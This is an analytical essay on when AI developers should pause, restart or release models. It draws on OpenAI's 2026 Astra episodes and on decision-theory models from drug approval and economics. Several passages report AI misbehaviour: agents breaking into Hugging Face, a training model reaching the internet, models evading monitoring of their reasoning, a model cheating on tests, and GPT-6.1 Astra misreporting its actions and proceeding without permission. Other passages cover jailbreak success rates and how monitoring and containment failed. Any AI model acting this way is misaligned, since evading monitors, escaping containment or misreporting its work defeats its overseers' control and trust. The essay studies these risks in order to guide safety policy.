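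OpenAI needed another 25 days to conclude that Astra had reached the Critical level. If it had waited for that conclusion before acting, Astra would have kept running under the weaker controls. Suppose that suspending the work for those weeks would cost $20 million if the model were harmless and prevent $500 million of damage if it were dangerous. Suspension would then break even if the probability that the model is dangerous were 20/520, or about 4%. Preliminary results can easily justify suspending work at that threshold, especially since the company can resume as soon as better evidence arrives.

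### What ten attempts can show

Tests of long cyberattacks often consist of only a few attempts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has them attack a simulated network, and one model succeeded in three of ten attempts. That suggests a success rate of 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a 7% success rate would succeed three or more times in ten only about one time in 40, and a model with a 65% rate would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely.

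Suppose the model had failed all ten times. A model with a true success rate r fails ten independent attempts with probability (1 − r)^10. This falls to 5% when r is about 26%, so ten failures would still be compatible with success in a quarter of attempts. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes many more attempts, because

0.99^n ≤ 0.05 only when n is at least 299.

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate still compatible with them |
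|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

After the first few rows, the limit is close to three divided by the number of attempts. Lowering the limit tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many attempts.

Even a success rate of 1% may be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts at that rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 7%, the bottom of the range for the Institute's result, ten attempts give about an even chance. A real target might notice the early failures and block further attempts, so the danger depends partly on how easily failed attempts can be detected.

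A single success can show that a model is able to do a task under some conditions, but even 299 failures can't rule that out, because they put an upper limit on the success rate only for the setup the testers used. Better elicitation might still bring the ability out.

A success isn't evidence of ability if the model cheated, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests, or had seen the answer during training. Success on a simulated network also doesn't show how the model would do against defenders who respond. Once testers have checked for these problems, one success is enough to show that the model can do the task, but not how reliably.

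For safeguards, this logic favours the attacker. One successful attempt proves that someone can get past a filter, but even 100 failures don't rule it out. Whether a test concerns the model or its safeguards, a single result can therefore be evidence of danger, while evidence of safety takes many. A company that required equal amounts of each would be favouring release.

### Restarting the largest run

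The August pause applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's system rewards good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained on 18 August that the company had stopped this training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It cited as reasons the preliminary evidence about Astra and a July incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved in that incident.

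OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It wanted to use smaller runs to study how the models behaved, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that a model acts as its developers intend. On 28 August it restarted the large run, saying it had put new safety and security requirements in place.

Restarting could be reasonable even though Astra looked more dangerous than before, because the model's own actions cause harm only if it is able to do something harmful, it tries to, and the safeguards fail to stop it. The following invented figures show how these three conditions can combine.

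| | Early August | Late August |
|---|---|---|
| The model has Critical ability | 60% | 95% |
| It attempts serious harm, if it has the ability | 20% | 10% |
| The safeguards fail to stop it | 30% | 15% |
| Probability of all three | 3.6% | 1.4% |

If B is 40 times A, the break-even probability is about 2.4%. OpenAI should then pause the run in early August and restart it in late August, even though by then it is much surer that the model is capable of serious attacks.

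The calculation depends on how often the safeguards fail when the model is misbehaving, which may be more often than usual. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in later tests, OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade monitoring of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions. The testers had mostly pushed the model to do this, so ordinary use may be safer. But if the late-August figure for failed safeguards were 60% instead of 15%, the total would be 5.7%, and the run should have stayed on hold.

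OpenAI could learn from a similar restart, which it described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A model built for long tasks had failed in ways the company's earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused employees' access, built new safeguards, and replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

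Such a replay is a sensible first test, because a safeguard that misses a known problem is unlikely to catch an unfamiliar one. But the engineers had already seen those failures when they designed the safeguards. A better test would hide some incidents from them until they had finished the design.

When OpenAI restarted the run in August, it reported the measures it had introduced but didn't publish a maximum rate of misbehaviour or a minimum rate of detection required for the run to resume. Having a new requirement in place is also weaker evidence than a test showing that it works. The company may have had such tests, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it resumed because the results were good or because the delay had become too expensive.

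In addition to the delay, OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the inference compute (the computation used to run a model) that it covered. That is still a much smaller burden than stopping the work, so good monitoring can make a pause unnecessary when the only alternative would be to continue without monitoring.

Anthropic also stopped some work that summer and restarted only part of it. In a post of 31 August, it reported halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. A partial restart makes sense if the evidence is better for some kinds of work than for others. OpenAI had checked its research workloads one by one, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments. Restarting work in parts keeps A low, because harmless work can continue. It also makes the two companies' pauses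 hard to compare, because outsiders don't know how much of each company's work had stopped or which evidence applied to which part.

### The case for releasing a Critical model

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It based the first conclusion on evidence about capability and the second on evidence about safeguards and behaviour.

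Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for building attacks from known software flaws. Because the model might have encountered those flaws during training, OpenAI made a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it developed working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

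These successes show that Astra can do such work, but they don't strictly show that it can do so in "many" critical systems, as one version of the threshold requires. OpenAI had to generalise from a few targets. That was reasonable, because skill at finding flaws in two very different, well-protected programs probably carries over to others, and waiting for a long list of successful attacks before calling the model Critical would have delayed the stricter controls during development.

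The evidence about safeguards was mixed. In a set of tests using jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse), OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If each jailbreak were an independent attempt, someone with ten of them would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one past Astra, and a more than 99% chance with Sol. Refusals alone would therefore not stop a persistent attacker. But OpenAI also uses filters outside the model and looks for misuse across conversations, so a failed refusal doesn't necessarily mean the attack succeeds.

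The evidence about behaviour improved the most. OpenAI built a test based on the July incident, in which a model faced very hard tasks and could try to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving them. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. OpenAI didn't give the number of tests in its September announcement. If there were 20, a model as prone to this as Sol would have less than a one in ten million chance of never trying. That would be overwhelming evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol, but weak evidence that it behaves well enough, because 20 tests without an attempt would also be compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

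The test also resembled an incident that OpenAI had been working to prevent. Astra might have learned to avoid that particular situation, or recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI acknowledged in the release's system card that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment results show about other situations.

In a broader comparison on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks based on internal work, OpenAI reported that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. The sample is large enough that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Total misbehaviour may still not fall, because if people give Astra three times as much work as Sol, half the rate produces one and a half times as many incidents.

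OpenAI released Astra in early September but restricted its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It planned to extend access later to people who defend computer systems. Limiting these functions to vetted users removes much of the danger from anonymous attackers and still gives ordinary customers most of what they want from the model.

According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the ordinary version's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task that a company runs through its own software will stop, so a false alarm does more damage in automated work. Making stopped tasks easier to resume would reduce this damage without making the monitor less sensitive.

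### The September pause

On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access, which OpenAI had meant to prevent. The model had been trying to identify the author of a blog post and used the access to send questions to a public chatbot. The incident did little harm, but it was direct evidence that containment had failed in a real training run after the summer's improvements.

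The monitoring worked better than the containment. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run was supposed to stop automatically but didn't, and staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026).

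In August, OpenAI set a rule that staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert about it is false. Requiring evidence to continue, rather than to pause, makes sense because pausing one run for an hour does little harm. Even if only one such alert in 50 is real, pausing is worthwhile as long as a missed incident is more than 49 times as bad as an unnecessary pause. But the rule helps only if the pause takes effect. If a monitor detects 95% of incidents and the stop mechanism works 80% of the time, together they promptly stop only 76% of incidents.

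OpenAI had also replayed the records of the July incident through its expanded monitoring. The new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A stop that took two and a half hours would still have come well before the breach. If a future model worked ten times as fast, the time from escape to breach would shrink to about three hours, leaving almost no margin, so a response time that was adequate for one model has to be tested again for a faster one.

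OpenAI paused its frontier training for 11 days after the September incident and resumed it on 1 October. It announced the restart only on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. During the pause, OpenAI used teams of agents, built on its most cyber-capable models, to search for ways out of the research environment. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions.

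The company took some reassurance from finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors, according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Its test for restarting was therefore that an easy escape would be noticed, which is an easier standard to meet than making escape impossible. This standard leaves the company dependent on stopping a run quickly, which had gone wrong in September.

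Finding and fixing many flaws improves security, but the result is hard to interpret as evidence because a high count may also be a sign that many others remain. One way to estimate how many is to compare two teams that search separately. Suppose the first finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably finds about half of all flaws, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones.

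OpenAI used its own models to search, which made a large search possible in 11 days. But the models in training may become more capable than the ones that searched, and a model with harmful goals might not report everything it found. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026), the company has reserved substantial computing power to continue the search. If the newest models take part, this addresses the gap in capability but makes the risk of unreported findings more serious.

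### A release stopped because of behaviour

During the training pause, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to the model it had released a few weeks earlier. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had become less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to go ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe (quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). The September incident involved a different model.

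OpenAI stopped this release because of evidence about the model's behaviour, not because of a new capability rating. The cyber thresholds alone would not have led to the decision, since OpenAI had already released a model rated Critical with safeguards. Thresholds based only on capability would treat GPT-6.1 Astra and its predecessor alike, even though Astra was more likely to misuse the same abilities.

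OpenAI also gave up relatively little by holding the model back. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, so they lost only the improvement. If the improvement from a new model is worth only a tenth of what the company would lose by having no model at all, A in the publishing example falls from 1 to 0.1. With B still at 19, the break-even probability falls from 5% to about 0.5%. Frequent releases therefore make it easier to skip one. OpenAI also hoped to preserve some of the work by training later models from the same base.

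The decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers wanted, because an assistant that misreports its actions and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a safety problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, according to thezvi. A better test of the company's commitment would be a useful, popular model that is dangerous mainly to people who are not OpenAI's customers.

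### Who checked the evidence

OpenAI made both restart decisions and produced most of the evidence for them. It had promised in August to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra's capabilities. But its announcement of the 28 August restart named no outside body that had examined the new safeguards or approved the decision.

METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to examine its AI monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored.

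Their review covered the monitoring system only up to 21 July, so it couldn't confirm that the expanded system was good enough for a restart in August or October. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published on 22 October. The evidence that the expanded system worked therefore came from OpenAI, since the best outside evidence was of flaws in an older version.

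The terms also limited what the public learned. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. The company could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. There are good reasons not to publish details of a company's unpatched weaknesses, but a regulator could read the full report in confidence, or the evaluators could state publicly whether the removed parts would change their conclusions.

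OpenAI's board has more power than any of these outsiders. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors the company's governance, says the Safety and Security Committee can supposedly halt a model's release. That power is useful only if the committee learns about a problem before the release decision. David Robinson, who led the writing of the Astra system card, resigned in October. thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes his argument that AI companies are not nearly careful enough and need to change their culture as well as their rules. Robinson's criticism carries weight because he knew how the company assembled its safety evidence, but it is general and doesn't show that any particular test result was wrong.

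### Safety cases

A week after the September incident, OpenAI proposed presenting such evidence more formally, in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. Engineers in other dangerous industries have long used them. The developer states its claim, gives evidence for each part of it and shows why the parts together are enough. When a developer gives only a list of test results, readers have to work out for themselves whether the evidence is enough.

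OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. This would put the burden of proof on those who want to continue training. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

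The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they include tracking how often models recognise tests and setting levels that would block further progress. They also recommend hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that reward it, so that training doesn't teach the model to conceal its intentions. Records of what agents do should be impossible to alter, because an investigation is worth little if the system being investigated can change them.

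The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to use inside the company or by customers. By November, OpenAI had extended a similar idea to those stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to customers. The company relies more on containment during training, when it knows less about how the model behaves, and more on alignment once the model has wider access. It was still citing GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back.

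A good safety case depends on choosing claims that the available evidence can support. To show by testing alone that a model will attempt a harmful action in fewer than one in a million tasks, a company would need about three million tests with no such attempt, and these would mean little if the model recognised the tests. It may be easier to show that a model in training can't reach the internet, because engineers can inspect how they built the network. OpenAI now trains its frontier models on stored copies of web pages for this reason. Staff still need some connections to run and monitor the experiments, so the argument depends on those connections being secure.

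The developer also has to state how much risk it will accept. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, which leaves the company or a regulator to decide what is unacceptable. Without that decision, a reviewer can check whether the argument is consistent but not whether there is enough evidence. OpenAI plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, but the company hasn't said what those improvements would be. Naming them now would make it harder to lower the standard later, when staying offline was holding back a model the company wanted to finish.

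## Models that derive the evidence bar from the costs of error

OpenAI's proposal for safety cases leaves open how much risk is acceptable. Statisticians and economists have addressed this kind of question with models that start from the harm each kind of error would cause. The most detailed model concerns drug approval, where researchers can use health statistics to estimate the harm from approving a bad drug and from rejecting a good one. Economic models of new technology have much less data, but they cover irreversible decisions and evidence that arrives only with time or through use.

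### Pricing the bar for a new drug

By convention, a new drug passes its trial only if a useless drug would have had at most a 2.5% chance of doing as well. This threshold came to medicine largely from manufacturing, and it is the same for fatal and mild diseases. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what threshold the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should use to minimise total harm to patients. Approving a useless drug that has side effects corresponds to under-regulation, and refusing an effective drug to over-regulation.

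An earlier version of the paper, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, sets out the method. A drug either works by a fixed amount or does nothing except cause side effects, and before the trial each is equally likely. Harm runs from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for death. Approving a useless drug does 0.07 of harm per patient, a figure from American statistics on the adverse effects of medical treatment. Refusing an effective drug does as much harm as the disease itself:

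severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease).

The trial also does harm, because some participants take a useless drug and a longer trial delays an effective drug for everyone else. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that each extra participant per group adds 0.004% of the harm of rejecting an effective drug. They then look for the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm.

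| | Pancreatic cancer | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of approving a useless drug | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Harm of refusing an effective drug | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Best number of participants per group | 1,027 | 2,414 |
| Best chance of passing a useless drug (2015 version) | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| The same figure in the 2019 version | 23.9% to 27.8% | 1.2% to 1.5% |

The looser pass mark does less harm to these patients than the conventional one, even though it lets through more than a quarter of useless drugs. Suppose 1,000 drugs for pancreatic cancer are tested and half of them work. A conventional trial with 80% power would pass 400 of the effective drugs and 12 or 13 of the useless ones. Each effective drug missed counts as 0.71 and each useless drug passed counts as 0.07, so the harm from its mistakes is 100 × 0.71 + 12.5 × 0.07, or about 72. The trial with the looser pass mark is almost the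 same size, but it passes 494 effective drugs and 139 useless ones, and the harm from its mistakes is about 14, a fifth as much.

Montazerhodjat and Lo also work backwards from a conventional trial with 90% power and find that it would be the best choice for a disease with a severity of only 0.02 and about 17,500 patients. The usual standard therefore suits a rare, mild disease, but regulators also apply it to common and deadly ones.

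These results depend on how accurate the harm figures are. The 0.07 is an average for all medical treatment, and an experimental cancer drug may be far more toxic. If its side effects were ten times as bad, approving a useless drug for pancreatic cancer would be about as harmful as refusing an effective one, and most of the case for a looser standard would disappear. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest using results from a drug's earlier trials to improve the estimate.

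The FDA has begun to consider such methods. Its draft, non-binding guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), covers trials that combine new data with earlier information. The guidance gives three ways to define success, one of which weighs benefits against risks or uses decision theory, according to *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

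An AI regulator would lack most of the inputs. There are no statistics on AI catastrophes from which to estimate B, and no figure for A comparable to the severity of a disease. The 50% starting probability has some justification in drug trials, because doctors randomise patients when they don't know which treatment is better. Nobody has a similar reason to think that half of all frontier models are dangerous. Patients also respond to a drug independently of one another, so a larger trial gives a more precise answer. More testing of an AI model may not add precision in the same way, because attackers copy each other's methods and the model may recognise that it is being tested. Both kinds of error in drug approval harm the same group of patients, and a regulator can ask them which they fear more. With AI, the customers who gain from a release may not be the people it harms.

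One conclusion does carry over: a single standard of proof will be too strict for some decisions and too lax for others.

### When a decision can't be undone

A company can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, but if it waits, it can still publish them later. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this kind of asymmetry in 1974, using the example of developing a natural area. They showed that people who expect to learn more about the area's value should count the lost chance to use that knowledge against developing it now, even if they don't mind risk. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open "option value".

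Suppose the probability of danger is 4% in the publishing example, where A = 1 and B = 19. The expected loss is 0.76 from publishing and 0.96 from never publishing, so a company that had to make a final decision now should publish. But suppose outside research will reveal whether the model is dangerous after a tenth of its useful life. If the company waits, it loses a tenth of the benefit when the model is safe and nothing when it is dangerous, for an expected loss of 0.096. Keeping the option to publish later therefore reduces the expected loss by about 0.66 compared with publishing now.

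The company should publish at once only if

p × 19 < (1 − p) × 0.1,

which requires a probability of danger below about 0.5%. The prospect of better evidence has made the bar for immediate publication almost ten times stricter, although A and B haven't changed.

If publishing later would do as much harm as publishing now, waiting for the research is worthwhile when it has at least a 13% chance of settling the question, but not when the chance is lower. Anyone who asks for a delay on these grounds should therefore be able to name the evidence that is coming.

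Restriction can also have irreversible effects. If restricting a model means doctors find a treatment a year later, the deaths it would have prevented in that year can't be undone. The argument from option value favours whichever action leaves more of the important choices open, and for a model with large medical benefits, it may take some work to establish which action that is.

### Learning by waiting and learning through use

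In the example, the evidence arrived whether or not the company released the model. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) sort earlier economic models by whether people learn about a technology by waiting or by using it, two assumptions that lead to nearly opposite advice.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models businesses in many sectors that can adopt a technology that raises productivity but may turn out to be dangerous. If it does, some may be unable to go back to their old methods. The paper assumes that society learns about the danger by waiting. It is best to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. Acemoglu and Lensman also found that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason for slower adoption. Businesses left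 to themselves adopt too quickly when they don't pay for all the damage.

Gradual adoption makes sense under this assumption. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous and, if it is, a 50% chance each year that the danger becomes apparent. After one year without trouble, the probability of danger falls to 5.3%, and after two years to 2.7%. A company with a break-even probability of 5% should therefore wait two years.

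Other economists assume that people learn mainly through use. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles consider algorithms that have uncertain effects on outsiders and that developers can test on a limited scale. They find that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing alone produces the best result for society. If testing is cheap, combining mandatory tests with liability for harm comes close to that result, even when a developer's liability is limited. Liability gives developers a reason to consider harm to outsiders that they could otherwise ignore.

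Joshua Gans (2025) argues in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that if regulators discover harms only by seeing AI in use, delaying adoption postpones that discovery as well as the benefits. He concludes that this generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it once a harm appears.

The publishing and hosting examples show how much depends on these assumptions. The table gives the highest probability of danger at which immediate release is the best choice, assuming that any evidence that comes will arrive after a tenth of the model's useful life and reveal whether the model is dangerous.

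| | No new evidence will come | Evidence comes with time | Evidence comes only through use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights (B = 19, irreversible) | 5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Host the model (B = 4, can be withdrawn) | 20% | 20% | 71% |

For the hosted model, the bar stays at 20% if evidence comes with time, because waiting gives up the benefits for a short period and releasing risks the harm for the same period. The bar rises to 71% if evidence comes only through use, because the company can release the model, watch what happens and withdraw it if it is dangerous, which limits the harm to a tenth of what is possible. With published weights, use may reveal the danger, but the company can no longer withdraw the model.

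The 71% is too high for any model that could do catastrophic damage in its first weeks, since the calculation spreads the harm evenly over the model's life. The figure is more realistic for frequent, smaller harms such as fraud. In practice, some evidence arrives without a release, such as laboratory research on biological risk, but developers often learn how people misuse a model only once they have customers.

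### A speed limit that adapts

Koh and Sanguanmoo's own model includes both kinds of learning. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale a technology, by developing it further or by giving it to more people, and it can never scale it back. Scaling further increases society's gains if the technology is good and its losses if it is bad. Scaling up provides information, and so does waiting at the same scale. The two kinds of learning can depend on each other, since some side effects appear only after enough time has passed.

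The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks with the technology than society would be. It may bear less of the harm than society, or keep an unusually large share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the firm wants or how it learns. The regulator can tax the firm, limit it or do both, and can base these rules on the firm's past choices.

An adaptive speed limit is a cap on scale that the regulator revises as it learns. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it controlled the technology itself, given what it knows, and sets the cap there. The firm can choose any scale below the cap and pays nothing. For example, a regulator might cap training runs at 10^26 operations for a year, then allow 3 × 10^26 if tests and another year of safety research are reassuring. If the results are bad, the cap stays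 where it is. It never falls, because the model assumes that nobody can reverse scaling.

Their first theorem is that this cap gives society the best worst-case guarantee across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences the model allows it. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, the regulator can do no better than choose the path itself, and the cap achieves that result. If the firm knows more, it might stop below the cap, but it is more eager than society to go ahead, so anything that persuades it to stop would also have persuaded society.

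Suppose society's break-even probability of danger is 20%, and the firm's is 50% because it bears only a quarter of the harm. If the firm stops voluntarily because it believes the probability is above 50%, society would also want it to stop. The proof is harder for a firm that holds back only to keep its options open, but Koh and Sanguanmoo show that society gains from this caution too.

The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep to its policy. A tax that looks sensible at first may look wrong once the firm's choices have revealed something about the firm. A firm that expects the regulator to change its policy may then adjust its behaviour to influence the new one. If the number of possible scales is finite, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that provides the first theorem's guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it. This is useful for governments,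 which can rarely bind their successors.

Both theorems depend on scaling being irreversible. This assumption fits published weights and research methods that have spread, but it fits hosted models less well because a company can withdraw them. The pauses of 2026 also showed that developers can stop and restart training. If scaling is reversible, a firm can learn through use at much less risk, and a cap that ignores this will be too low.

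The theorems also depend on the regulator knowing how much society would gain or lose at each scale, how likely danger is at the outset, and what kind of information to expect. They protect society if the regulator is ignorant about the firm, but not if it is wrong about A and B. If it puts B at a tenth of its true value, it will set the cap too high, and the guarantee will apply to the wrong goal. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should decide.

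The model also assumes a single firm that is always too eager to release. It doesn't cover a company that holds back a useful release for fear of a scandal, or one that rushes because a rival is close behind.

Even so, the result supports an adaptive limit on scale itself, with a regular decision about whether the latest evidence justifies scaling further. The European line at 10^25 operations, by contrast, only adds duties above that scale, and it stays in place until the Commission finds a reason to move it, whatever regulators have learned in the meantime.

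Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have caused no significant harm and have taught people a great deal. That outcome is weak evidence about whether the letter was reasonable. A 5% probability of serious harm might have justified a pause at the time, and would still have left a 95% chance of a good outcome. Koh and Sanguanmoo published this version in June 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

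### Choosing without a probability

All these models need a starting probability of danger. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that people often state such probabilities with little credible basis. They write about how humans and machines cope with missing data, not about whether to release an AI model, but the decision rules they describe apply to that choice.

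One rule, maximin, picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. For a model that might be dangerous, this means releasing it to nobody, even if the possible harm is tiny and the possible benefit enormous. Minimax regret instead picks the action whose maximum regret is smallest, where regret is how far an action falls short of the best one available in the same circumstances. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the two rules, which lead to the same choice only in special cases.

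Suppose a company can give a share x of users access to a model, and that gains and harms are proportional to x. If the model is safe, the company should have released it to everyone, so its regret is (1 − x) × A. If the model is dangerous, it should have released it to nobody, so its regret is x × B. A larger x reduces the first regret and increases the second, so the maximum is smallest where they are equal:

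(1 − x) × A = x × B, which gives x = A / (A + B).

With A = 1 and B = 19, the company should release the model to 1/20 of users, or 5%. Its regret is then 0.95 whether the model is safe or dangerous, compared with a maximum of 1 for releasing it to nobody and 19 for releasing it to everyone. The 5% equals the break-even probability, but here it is the share of users who should have access when nobody can say how likely danger is.

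The maximum regret is 0.95, only slightly below the 1 under full restriction, because B is so much larger than A. With B = 4, the share rises to 20% and the maximum regret falls to 0.8.

A company that trusts its estimate of p, the probability of danger, would do better to release to everyone or to nobody, unless it expects to learn from a partial release. If p is 3%, releasing to everyone has an expected loss of 0.57. If p is 10%, releasing to nobody has an expected loss of 0.90. Releasing to 5% of users, the minimax-regret choice, has an expected loss of 0.95 in both cases. Minimax regret is therefore useful mainly to people who can't agree on a probability or don't trust their estimate.

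The rule can also use partial knowledge. Two careful experts in the first section put the same model at 2% and 30%. If the company takes these as the limits of the plausible range and measures regret by expected loss, the best share is about 11%. If a test narrows the range to between 2% and 8%, the share rises to 50%. Once the whole range is below 5%, the company should release the model to everyone.

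Charles Manski (2007) had proposed something similar for medicines in *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval*. Companies could sell a new drug to a limited number of patients while long trials continued. The better the evidence, the more patients could have it, until the regulator made a final decision. In slides for the National Academies, he describes limited-term sales licences as a way for the FDA to do this. They are his second choice, because society would learn more by randomly assigning patients to the new and old treatments.

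Partial release is meant for cases where the regulator doesn't yet know whether a drug is beneficial or harmful, so that giving it to everyone or to nobody risks a larger mistake. The blog Healthcare Economist objects that it is hard to justify limiting the sale of a beneficial drug, and that there is no reason to sell one that may be harmful. This would be right if the regulator knew which kind of drug it had.

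A stronger objection for AI is that harm may not be proportional to the number of users. If a company sends a model's weights to 5% of those who want them, any recipient can copy them for everyone else. A dangerous model then does the full 19 units of harm, and if the model is safe, customers who respect the restriction still lose most of its benefit. Partial release doesn't work in this case, so the company has to choose between publishing the weights and not publishing them.

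Limiting the number of customers also fails if the harm begins inside the company, because it doesn't stop a model from sabotaging its developer's research. It works less well if attackers try harder than others to get in. If they are ten times as likely as ordinary users to obtain access, the best share of users to admit falls from 5% to about 0.5%. If vetting makes them only a tenth as likely, the best share rises to about 34%, so careful vetting can matter more than the number of users admitted.

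The rule still depends on which possibilities the company takes seriously. If the company includes a catastrophe with B at a million times A, it should release the model to one user in a million. Dominitz and Manski warn against ruling out possibilities without good reason, which they call "incredible certitude", and also against considering so many that credible information no longer counts. Minimax regret doesn't determine where to stop between those extremes, so part of the disagreement over p becomes a disagreement over which worst case to consider.

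### The dispute over the two costs

People who want strict thresholds usually emphasise the worst outcomes. Suppose a dangerous model would do $1 billion of damage in 99% of cases and $1 trillion in the other 1%. The average damage is about $11 billion, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the rare catastrophe. If restricting a safe model costs $500 million, restriction is worthwhile once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds about 4%. An analyst who leaves out the catastrophe would put that figure at 33%, and one who thinks the catastrophe is ten times less likely would put it at 20%. No test can distinguish a 1% chance of catastrophe from a 0.1% chance using the evidence available today, so much of the disagreement over thresholds may persist even with more testing.

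Opponents emphasise lost benefits, and the drug analysis partly supports them, since refusing an effective drug for pancreatic cancer is ten times as bad as approving a useless one. An AI model that speeds up medical research could have a large A for the same reason. But A includes only the benefits lost to the restriction, which may be a small part of AI's total value to medicine.

How much risk the benefits could justify also depends on values. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones found that the acceptable extinction risk depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value to people who are already well off. The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also extends lives, because people are then trading one risk of death against another.

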